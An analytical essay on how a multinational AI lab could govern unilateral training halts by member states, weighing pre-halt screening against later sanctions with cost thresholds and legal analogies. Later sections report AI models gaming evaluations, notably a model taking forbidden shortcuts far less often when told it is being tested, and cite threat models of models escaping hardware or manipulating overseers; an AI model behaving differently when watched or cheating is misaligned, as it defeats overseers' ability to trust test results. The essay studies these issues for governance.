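# Unilateral AI Training Halts: Screening Them in Advance or Punishing Abuse Afterward

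## What is a unilateral training halt, and how could one be abused?

A unilateral training halt happens when one government stops the training of an AI system without the consent of the other governments sharing the project. The idea comes from proposals for a *joint lab*, a frontier AI project (one at the leading edge of what AI can do) that several states own and govern together. Some of these proposals would let each member state stop the work alone, as protection against a dangerous model or an overbearing partner. A member could abuse this power by citing safety when its real aim is to delay the project or to bargain. The lab's designers can require every halt to pass a check before it takes effect, or they can let it take effect at once and punish abuse later.

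No joint lab exists yet, so evidence on how to control a halt has to come from theoretical models, draft laws such as the US bills on stopping AI models, and stop powers in other fields. One proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is for a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and methods for aborting training at signs of dangerous capabilities. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that would otherwise grow more dependent in a world where AI is split between two sides.

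### What stopping a run involves

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model large amounts of text and, in each round, adjusts the numbers inside it (its parameters) to improve its predictions. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites Meta's use of 32,000 chips for a model with nearly two trillion parameters. In every round, the chips exchange results and wait for the slowest one to finish, so one chip that drops out can idle all the others that depend on it. Chip-hours keep accruing while training is stopped.

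Training runs routinely stop by accident. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the run in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of training systems. Engineers save *checkpoints*, periodic copies of the model and everything else needed to resume the run. After a failure, the run restarts from the latest good checkpoint and loses only the work done since. A deliberate halt can also use checkpoints, and engineers can save a fresh one before stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of a hypothetical project under the US government alone, describes pausing a run as technically uncomplicated and expects the delay to come from obtaining permissions.

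So a halt need not destroy much, but it delays the run, and delay is expensive because chips lose value even when idle. An operator could reduce the loss by giving the idle chips other jobs, unless the halt shuts down the whole data center. The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A thirty-day halt is about a ninth as long as a nine-month run.

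### The Intelsat for AGI plan

The philosopher William MacAskill described a plan for a joint AI lab with a unilateral halt in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that member states had votes according to their use of the system, and that a company created by the US government managed it for the first 15 years. The AGI plan also favors the US. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the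 US runs the project day to day. The plan is unfinished, Forethought does not currently intend to pursue it, and MacAskill expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it is unusually useful here because it includes numbers and a draft treaty.

The nine founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are based on investment. The US holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% in total. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing with the project, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%, but companies that invest get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

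Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the US. The data centers would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could access. Forethought says the switches guard against defection by the US, for example if it seized the data centers after creating AGI. A kill switch would give a country with 2% of the votes far more influence than its vote does. MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept this, and mentions a milder variant in which each founding member owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own share if others break the agreement.

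The draft treaty that accompanies the plan never mentions the switches, so it has no rules on when a member may use one, who reviews the use, or what happens to a member that misuses one. Its list of major decisions includes choosing the contractor, deploying a model and amending the treaty, but not stopping a run. Read literally, the treaty therefore lets a simple majority stop or restart a run, and the US holds that majority by itself. The treaty text also omits the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which appears only in the summary of the plan. "Enforcement" of the project's agreements does count as a major decision. If that includes punishing misuse of a switch, it needs two-thirds of the votes, and the other members could not punish the US without its consent.

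These gaps are forgivable in a rough note, but any real treaty would have to fill them. That would be awkward, because the majority that would check the switch is the party the switch exists to restrain. If the switch only cuts the power, a reviewer can reverse the decision and the run can resume from a checkpoint, but if it wrecks the chips, a reviewer can only assign blame afterward.

### Why a member would want to act alone

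MacAskill's reason for letting one member halt training is fear of a dominant partner. The other reason is that the model itself may become dangerous before training ends. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently capable model might copy itself out of the developer's hardware, speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor, or manipulate its overseers. New abilities can surprise the developers who trained the model. A member that sees signs of danger may not have time to win a vote, and the colleagues it must persuade have staked money and prestige on the run. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that, inside a project without safeguards, organizational incentives favor the staff who make the least cautious assessment of risk.

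It is hard to arrange for one leader to be able to halt training alone. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting the US president order an immediate stop, but also proposes cutting the data centers off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. The order would have to go through a designated person inside the project. In a joint lab with half its capacity in the United States, that person might be carrying out a foreign leader's order against the wishes of the host government.

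### Genuine, mistaken and pretextual halts

In a *genuine halt*, a member acts in good faith and the run is dangerous. In a *mistaken halt*, the member acts in good faith but the run is safe. In a *pretextual halt*, the member cites safety while acting for another purpose, such as delay or bargaining power. *False halt* covers both mistaken and pretextual halts where the difference does not matter.

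The difference between a mistaken halt and a pretextual one matters a good deal for punishment. Honest members will make mistakes, probably many, because experts disagree about the risks, and tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. To the other members, the two kinds of halt look the same, because in both cases training has stopped, the halt is losing money, and the run turns out to be safe. A reviewer who learns that the run was safe still doesn't know why the member stopped it. A member acting in bad faith may also happen to stop a run that really was dangerous, which would make the halt look honest.

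Governments also have mixed motives. Suppose a member's safety institute reports an alarming test result, and its industry ministry notes that a month's delay would help the national AI program. Both affect the member's decision to halt. One reasonable test is whether it would have halted if the delay had brought it no advantage, but the member itself may not know the answer.

### What an abuser stands to gain

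A halt could give a rival time to catch up. Members of the Intelsat for AGI project would promise not to train frontier models outside it, so a member hoping to catch up would have to be cheating already or preparing to leave. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on finding out what works. A competitor that learns what works could in principle reproduce the result for much less, and a member of a joint lab might learn it from the inside. The evidence that catching up is easy is thin, however. If it were easy, followers should spend relatively more on final runs and less on experiments, but of the two smaller Chinese companies that Denain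 and Wu examined, MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not. A single 30-day halt would also gain a rival at most 30 days, which would help a program that was nearly level, but one that lagged by a year would need many halts.

A member may gain more by threatening a halt to win concessions than by actually halting a run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on AI chips with built-in devices for verifying or enforcing agreed rules, considers a mutual veto through which blocs of states could disable much of one another's AI computing. The report does not expect states to use the veto regularly, but lagging states could use the threat of it to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. The report also warns about chips that lock unless every approving state signs a periodic update, because one state could refuse to sign until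 it received excessive concessions. These vetoes apply to separate national programs, but a member of a joint lab could bargain in the same way. If it wants a larger share of the profits, or a data center on its own territory, it can let the others know that its scientists are uneasy about the run. If the others give in, there is no halt to review afterward.

Whether such pressure counts as abuse is disputable. The same report presents a case for accepting vetoes because AI development affects everyone and perhaps should proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. On that view, halting a run to get a fairer deal is one of the proper uses of a veto. Even so, a member that uses safety as a pretext to get money makes the next honest warning harder to believe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that others might mistake an unverifiable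 claim of rogue AI behavior for a trick to make them overcautious, and each exposed pretext would give them more reason to suspect one.

The third motive is commercial. MacAskill's project would contract its development work out to one or more companies. A government would have a reason to slow the training run if its national champion lost the contract or its software industry expected the new model to undercut its products, though it would be very unlikely to give that reason in public.

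### The life of a halt

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for staff inside a US project is the closest thing to a published procedure. An employee who suspects imminent danger can stop the run immediately through a designated contact. Those responsible might then have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses need more senior approval, and the board makes the final decision on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might sabotage the project "under the guise of safety concern", and considers an alternative in which staff submit pause requests for quick review before anything stops. Whether that would be safe depends on how fast a loss of control could unfold, which nobody knows.

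A halt between states would have five stages. First, a member claims that a training run is dangerous. The halt takes effect when training stops. A reviewer, perhaps a technical panel or the other members, then examines the claim and reaches a finding, and a penalty may follow.

Under *ex ante screening*, a halt must pass review before it takes effect, and training continues in the meantime. Under *stop-first review*, the halt takes effect at once and the reviewer may then lift it. An *ex post sanction* is a penalty on a member after a finding that its halt was abusive, such as a fine, a loss of votes or the loss of the switch. That finding requires more than a decision to lift a halt, because the reviewer must judge the member's motive as well as the safety of the run. The procedure for staff has no penalty stage, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants employees to be able to raise concerns without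 fear of retaliation. The same concern applies to governments, since members that fear a penalty may withhold genuine halts, an effect known as *chilling*.

### A standing example

An invented example helps to compare these arrangements. None of its figures is an estimate. A joint lab has nine members. A stopped day costs $100 million and a halt lasts 30 days, so each halt costs $3 billion. One halt in ten is genuine, and the rest are false. A dangerous run has 100 days left, and on each of those days there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $1 billion a day, so blocking a genuine halt costs about $100 billion. (The exact figure is nearer $95 billion, because the disaster can happen only once.)

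The invented halt's cost of $100 million a day is high for a single run today. In Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total, enough to cover only a few days of the halt. The daily cost is about what one leading company now spends on all its computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over $100 million a day. MacAskill has even larger runs in mind, and writes that on current trends the largest will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

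If the members shared the $3 billion cost of a halt in proportion to their investment under the Intelsat for AGI plan, the US would bear about $1.6 billion, and the other eight founders would bear about $56 million each on average. A government with that average share would therefore gain by imposing a month's delay if it valued the delay at $60 million.

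## Is it worse to block a genuine stop or to honor a false one?

Someone has to decide whether a halt stands. It could be a technical panel, the other members, or the drafters, who would write a rule into the treaty beforehand. In the running example, blocking a genuine halt costs about $100 billion and honoring a false one costs $3 billion. But nine in ten halts are false, so the lab will have many more chances to honor a false halt than to block a genuine one.

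### The threshold

Let g be the chance that a halt is genuine, L the loss from blocking a genuine halt, and C the cost of honoring a false one. Blocking a halt has an expected cost of gL, and honoring it has an expected cost of (1 − g)C. The lab should honor the halt when

gL > (1 − g)C, which is the same as g > C / (L + C).

With the example's figures the threshold is 3/103, or about 2.9%. Since 10% of halts are genuine, the lab should honor a halt about which it knows nothing else. Blocking would cost $10 billion on average, and honoring would cost $2.7 billion. (This ignores the chips that sit idle during a genuine halt. Including them raises the threshold to 3%.)

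Most of the runs a lab stops under this rule will be safe. The lab could honor 33 false halts for every genuine one, at a cost of $99 billion, and still come out slightly ahead. So a member whose halt turns out to be mistaken may well have made the right decision, which is a problem for proposals to punish false halts afterward.

Only the ratio of L to C matters. The table gives the threshold for several values of each.

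| Cost of honoring a false halt (C) | L = $10 billion | L = $100 billion | L = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 23% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| $30 billion | 75% | 23% | 2.9% |

L is the least certain number here because it is the size of the disaster times its daily chance times the days left in the run, and nobody can currently estimate that daily chance to within a factor of ten. If it is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, L falls to $10 billion, the threshold rises to 23%, and the lab should block a halt that has a 10% chance of being genuine. L also assumes that the halt ends the danger. If the lab restarts the run after 30 days without having found the fault, it has only postponed the loss. If investigators would find the fault half the time, and the daily chance is 0.1%, L is $50 billion and the threshold is 5.7%.

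### The same rule in court

American judges face a similar choice when a plaintiff asks for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that restrains the defendant until the court can hold a trial. The judge must act on incomplete evidence, and either decision may cause harm that no later judgment can repair. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed a method for choosing, which *Injunctions by the Numbers* (Silberman, 1987) quotes at length. For each side, the judge multiplies the irreparable loss it would suffer from a wrong decision by the chance that it is in the right. The judge then chooses the option with the smaller expected loss.

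Posner (1986), writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. He held that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. If the halting member is the plaintiff, P is g, Hp is L and Hd is C, so the rule is the same as the lab's. Posner also allowed judges to add harm to third parties on either side. For a joint lab, third-party harm would make up most of L, since most of the people an AI disaster could hurt live outside the nine member states.

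The courts count only irreparable harm, which favors the halting member because a disaster is irreparable. The member could repay the cost of idle chips later, if the treaty required it to and it had the funds. The stapler maker was insolvent, and for Posner this was the main reason the distributor could not wait for damages. But the month the lab loses is also irreparable, because money can't restore it.

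Other judges and scholars disliked the formula. Silberman thought it clarified nothing and disguised an attempt to give appeals courts more control over trial judges. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, decided the same year, Judge Will objected that the formula was new but presented as a summary of existing law. Leubsdorf had conceded that hard figures were "impractical", and Posner offered the formula only as an aid to analysis. These are good reasons not to write a 2.9% threshold into a treaty.

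The formula still helps show what other tests would do. Silberman describes a stricter approach, which two other federal circuits then used, that required the plaintiff to prove each element separately, including a sufficient likelihood of winning. A member with a 10% chance of being right would probably fail that test however great the danger. A treaty that required a member to show that a run was "probably" dangerous would block every halt in the standing example whose evidence was no better than average.

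Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argued that Posner had counted the harm from each error but not the undeserved gain to the other side. Lichtman's version is P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp), where Bp is the plaintiff's gain from a wrongful injunction and Bd is the defendant's gain from a wrongful refusal. The amendment fits pretextual halts well. If a month's delay is worth $1 billion to a member's own AI program, C rises to $4 billion and the threshold to 3.8%.

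Lichtman argues that undeserved gains encourage people to bring doubtful cases, so one member's gain from a false halt can harm the world even if the gain itself does not. In a joint lab, this would mean more pretextual halts and so a lower g. The designers could account for this effect either in g or in the harm they assign to honoring a false halt, but they should not count it in both.

### What a stopped day costs

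Epoch AI has modeled a typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large American cloud company. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $23 million a day, so the invented $100 million a day would pay for a very large installation of about 4.3 gigawatts. The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. The annual cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven, so $100 million a day would pay for between 2.8 and 5.2 gigawatts. A 30-day halt at a single one-gigawatt site would cost about $700 million, and the threshold would be only 0.7% with L still at $100 billion.

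Switching the machines off saves little of this cost. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of such a site at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year, so nine-tenths of the annual cost is money already spent on equipment. Some operating expenses, such as maintenance and property tax, would also continue. The model leaves out the lab's researchers, who would be waiting too, though they could do other work during the month.

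Each day of a halt will probably cost more as training sites grow. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and Axel Campos found in September 2026 that the record power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site grows from one gigawatt to 4.3 in about 21 months. That alone doesn't make halts harder to justify, because a larger run may produce a more dangerous model, and L may grow as fast as C.

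### Ground lost to rivals

The usual case for honoring doubtful halts understates C, because it weighs a disaster against only some idle chips, and rivals outside the lab keep working during the halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. By their estimate, a 30-day halt would use up about a sixth of the lead.

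Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models in more detail how a follower catches up. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means learning what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as less is left to copy. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In Gan's equations, a 30-day halt at the start closes about an eighth of the gap. The agreement with Scher and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them. The model is more informative about what would help the follower catch up sooner. With as much computing power as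 the leader, the same follower would need only 4.4 months.

Lost ground matters most if the rival is less careful, because a false halt can then make a disaster more likely. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post on countries that stay outside a pause, warns that the most responsible actors slow down while the reckless race ahead. In Gan's model, when the follower is racing, some rules that lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late, when AI is already very capable and the follower can catch up. Halts might well come late too, because stronger models are more likely to produce alarming test results.

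The lab's own members might also become less careful after losing ground. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

In the standing example, blocking a halt costs $10 billion on average and honoring one costs $2.7 billion, so honoring is better unless it adds more than $7.3 billion in expected harm. The lab would do better to block a halt if honoring it raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.73 percentage points.

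There are reasons to doubt that a false halt of one month would give a rival a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of the race is less likely to gain such an advantage than people often suppose, partly because it must first keep control of its own AI, and racing makes that harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a game between two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. The leader can pause alone and still benefit, because its rival also has a reason to avoid the disaster. This works only if the rival believes in the danger, and a rival that correctly sees a halt as false has no reason to slow down. Even then, if the halted run was safe, the rival's next model may be safe too, and the danger lies in what a careless rival does with the lead later.

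A single halt is unlikely to add 0.73 percentage points of risk if the lab is six months ahead, but it could if the lab is only five weeks ahead. In the Forethought note, MacAskill proposes building a large lead through training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, partly so that the project has time to stop for a few months at crucial points. False halts would use up time saved for genuine ones.

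### Other costs of delay

Delay also postpones any benefits from the model, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their own proposal. If the finished model would be worth $120 billion a year to the members, a month's delay would cost them $10 billion, raising C to $13 billion and the threshold to 11.5%. The lab should then block a halt with a 10% chance of being genuine. If customers could use a competitor's model in the meantime, they would lose less.

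Members may also quit. MIRI's team worries that a state might abandon a pause and join the race if it thought another state was about to win. A member of a joint lab that had paid for several false halts would have a different reason to leave, and the lab would lose that member's money and some engineers who know how the model works. If the US left the Intelsat for AGI project, the project would lose its largest investor and half of its computing capacity. Even a 1% chance that a false halt would break up a project worth $500 billion adds $5 billion to C. MIRI's draft agreement discourages departures by requiring a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its AI chip clusters. A joint lab could adopt a similar rule, though it would be hard to enforce against the US.

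False halts also weaken later alarms, though only slowly if members update their estimate of g sensibly. Members that had seen ten halts, one of them genuine, would have to see 25 more false ones in a row before the genuine share fell below 2.9%. Politicians would probably lose patience much sooner, and might then block a halt that was still worth honoring based on the estimate of g.

With g at 10%, the lab should honor halts as long as C is below about $11 billion. The idle chips alone cost far less than that, but adding the lost benefits and the risk of a breakup brings C to $18 billion. These amounts are invented, but they suggest that comparing a disaster with only a month of idle chips leaves out costs that could change the decision.

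### Can a large enough disaster justify every halt?

The $1 trillion figure for L, the loss from a disaster, could also be far too low. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and extinction would be a far greater loss than $1 trillion. But if L is set high enough, almost any halt passes the test.

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) studied this problem in attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Posner had valued the loss at $600 trillion, starting from only $50,000 per life because people demand less compensation for small risks. Johnson objected that a death should not be valued less because it was unlikely. At a standard $5 million per life, the loss of six billion people comes to $30 quadrillion, and counting five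 billion years of future lives brings it to $3.87 septillion. But American tort law generally awards nothing for an instant death with no surviving family, so one could also argue that the loss was zero. Johnson concluded that cost–benefit analysis was of little help.

In the running example, a dangerous run has roughly a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If a disaster would cause a loss of $30 quadrillion, Johnson's figure, then L is $3 quadrillion and a halt passes the test if it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine. Including future lives lowers that threshold to about one in 130 trillion. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance that a halt is genuine from a one-in-a-billion chance, so a member could pass the test just by mentioning extinction. Johnson feared that courts that worked this way would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors, but he thought it equally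 unacceptable for them to refuse such cases.

Johnson's solution is to examine how reliable the claims about risk are. A judge who cannot follow the physics can still ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of argument is, and whether groupthink or self-interest has affected the people making it. Johnson applied these questions to the physicists' assurances of safety and found them weak. Someone reviewing a halt would have to question both sides, since the member that stops the run and the staff who want to continue it may both be biased.

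A policy of honoring every halt would also cost much more than $3 billion. Twelve halts in a row would stop the lab for a year, and a member that could always get another halt would have a permanent veto over the project. The members should compare L with the cost of honoring every halt.

I think the best reply is that a halt could help a careless rival. If a disaster would be so bad that the cost of idle chips hardly matters, the decision depends on whether the halt makes a disaster less likely overall. In the running example, blocking a halt carries about a 1% risk of disaster, because there is a 10% chance that the run is dangerous and a 10% chance that a dangerous run ends badly. If honoring the halt would add more than 1 percentage point of risk by helping the rival, the lab should block it, whether the disaster costs $1 trillion or $1 septillion. People who fear extinction most can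 accept this. MIRI's team thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, and wants one that covers everybody.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far we have taken g as given, but it depends on how many members hold a switch. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error. The action happens if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the larger the group, the more likely that estimate is to be badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It applies equally when any member can block something the others want, as with a veto in the UN Security Council.

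If N members err independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if each of the joint lab's nine members has a 3% chance per year of halting training by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year is 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%.

Giving more members a switch increases genuine halts less than mistaken ones. Suppose the lab has a 3% chance each year of starting a dangerous run, and each member has an even chance of noticing. If only one member had a switch, genuine halts would occur in 1.5% of years and mistaken ones in about 3%, so about a third of halts would be genuine (g ≈ 1/3). With nine switches, somebody would almost certainly notice a dangerous run, but genuine halts still could not occur in more than 3% of years, while mistaken ones would occur in nearly a quarter, reducing g to about 11%.

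Nine switches are still better than one when L is this much larger than C. With one switch, the lab misses half of the dangerous runs, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion a year, and mistaken halts cost another $90 million. With nine, it misses almost none, and mistaken halts cost about $800 million. The increases in dangerous runs caught and in mistaken halts are both smaller if the members rely on the same tests. If all nine always make the same judgment, they catch no more dangerous runs than one member would and make no more mistaken halts.

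Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members pool their evidence before acting, or hold a vote. In a joint lab, though, a vote would take away the independence that the switches are meant to protect. They also suggest that a member deciding alone allow for the curse by asking why the others, who have seen similar evidence, are still willing to train. In one version of the model, with errors as large as the real variation in value, each of two agents should act only if the action seems better than neutral by about half a standard deviation, and each of four only if it seems better by a full standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that agents who understand the curse can correct for it, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such.

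Correcting too much for the unilateralist's curse would also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many valuable acts, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, came from people whose peers would have voted against them. Where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. A small state deciding whether to stop an American-led project would face plenty of such pressure.

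These remedies work only against honest errors. A member that profits from delay has not misjudged the run, so it has no reason to correct itself. If each member also had a 3% yearly chance of making a pretextual halt, at least one false halt would occur in 42% of years, and g would fall to about 7%. That is above the 2.9% threshold but below the 9.1% threshold that applies when a false halt costs $10 billion.

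## What can a check before the halt catch, and what does it miss?

A member that halts training for its own profit will not correct itself, so the lab may want someone else to check the halt before it takes effect, which is called ex ante screening. The reviewer can err by approving a false halt or blocking a genuine one. In the running example, honoring 100 halts wastes $270 billion on the 90 false ones. A reviewer who blocked 60 of those would save $180 billion, enough to make up for blocking one genuine halt but not two. This calculation excludes the danger that builds up while training continues during the review.

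### The choices in a screen

The drafters first have to choose who will review a halt. The other members could vote, but they have money invested in the training run. Experts know more about AI, but governments may not accept their verdict. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts for a related job, deciding when states can safely relax a limit on training. States might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. Finke expects states to see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty, and a government would surely feel the same if the experts had just refused its halt.

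The member must also show that a condition for halting has been met, and Finke points out that the conditions that best capture the true risk are generally the hardest to verify. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a trigger that is easy to verify. They would require a pause when a run exceeds a set amount of computation, because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought of. But a joint lab would exist to carry out the largest runs in the world, and nearly all of them would exceed that amount, so the threshold would not help a reviewer tell a genuine halt from a false one.

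A more useful rule would require the member to write a short claim that names the hazard, explains how it could cause harm and includes whatever evidence the member has. The reviewer would then need a standard for judging the claim. The earlier threshold of 2.9% suggests a standard like "a credible possibility of disaster", which is far below "probably dangerous".

The treaty also needs a deadline and a default outcome if the reviewer is divided or silent when the deadline arrives. This default could matter more than the standard of proof, since experts who disagree about AI risk in general will often disagree about a particular run. If the default is to block the halt, members who want training to continue can win by stalling. If the default is to allow it, a member with a weak case can send the panel 5,000 pages and wait for the deadline. Stalling might cost the lab $100 billion, while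 overloading the panel costs it $3 billion, so the default should be to allow the halt.

### The case for screening

Screening works best against crude pretexts. Suppose a member demands a halt two days after its national champion lost the development contract, but names no hazard and offers no test result. A reviewer could reject the demand in an afternoon, and training would continue without interruption. If 20 of the 90 false halts were this crude, blocking them would save $60 billion without putting any genuine halt at risk.

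The reviewer does not have to work out why the member wants to stop. A government with selfish motives and good evidence should get its halt, because its motives don't change how dangerous the run is. An honest government with no evidence may be refused, but nobody has to accuse it of lying. This is an advantage over punishment, which would require the lab to find one of its own owners guilty of bad faith and then go on working with it.

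Screening also reduces what a member can gain by threatening a halt. If a reviewer must approve the halt first, the other members can refuse the member's demands and leave it to seek approval.

Governments have little reason to hold back warnings, honest or dishonest, because a member whose claim is refused faces no further consequence. A member could submit a new claim every week until one got through, unless the treaty limited repeat claims to those with new evidence.

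### What a reviewer can learn in days

Most pretexts would be less crude. A government with a safety institute and a motive to delay could run hundreds of tests on the model and submit the worst result. The reviewer would have to judge how alarming that result was, and recent work on testing suggests this is getting harder.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has tracked how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than anticipated. The institute published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One problem is that models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether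 it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audit of the same model. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model flagged a substantive choice as shaped by awareness of being tested. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior overall.

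*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheats less when told it is being evaluated. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative, done in a couple of days on one environment, but it shows how a model could pass a safety test and behave worse afterward.

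Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its score if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. So a member could honestly report an alarming score that came from a model misunderstanding the test.

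A weak test may not be worth waiting for. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the halt is genuine, and the test gives an alarming result in 60% of dangerous runs and 30% of safe ones. An alarming result raises the chance to 18%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 6%. Both are above the 2.9% threshold for blocking, so the reviewer should allow the halt either way. To justify blocking it, a reassuring result would have to be at least 3.7 times as likely in a safe run as in a dangerous one. Tests that models can recognize will often not reach that ratio.

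Measures of capability have a similar problem. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose success is hard to check. Those tasks include choosing a research direction, which is important if the fear is that a model will speed up AI research beyond human control.

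Even on the easier tasks, the exact figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the rate of growth held up well. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a treaty allowed halts once a model's horizon reached 20 hours, a model measured at 20 could have a true horizon anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

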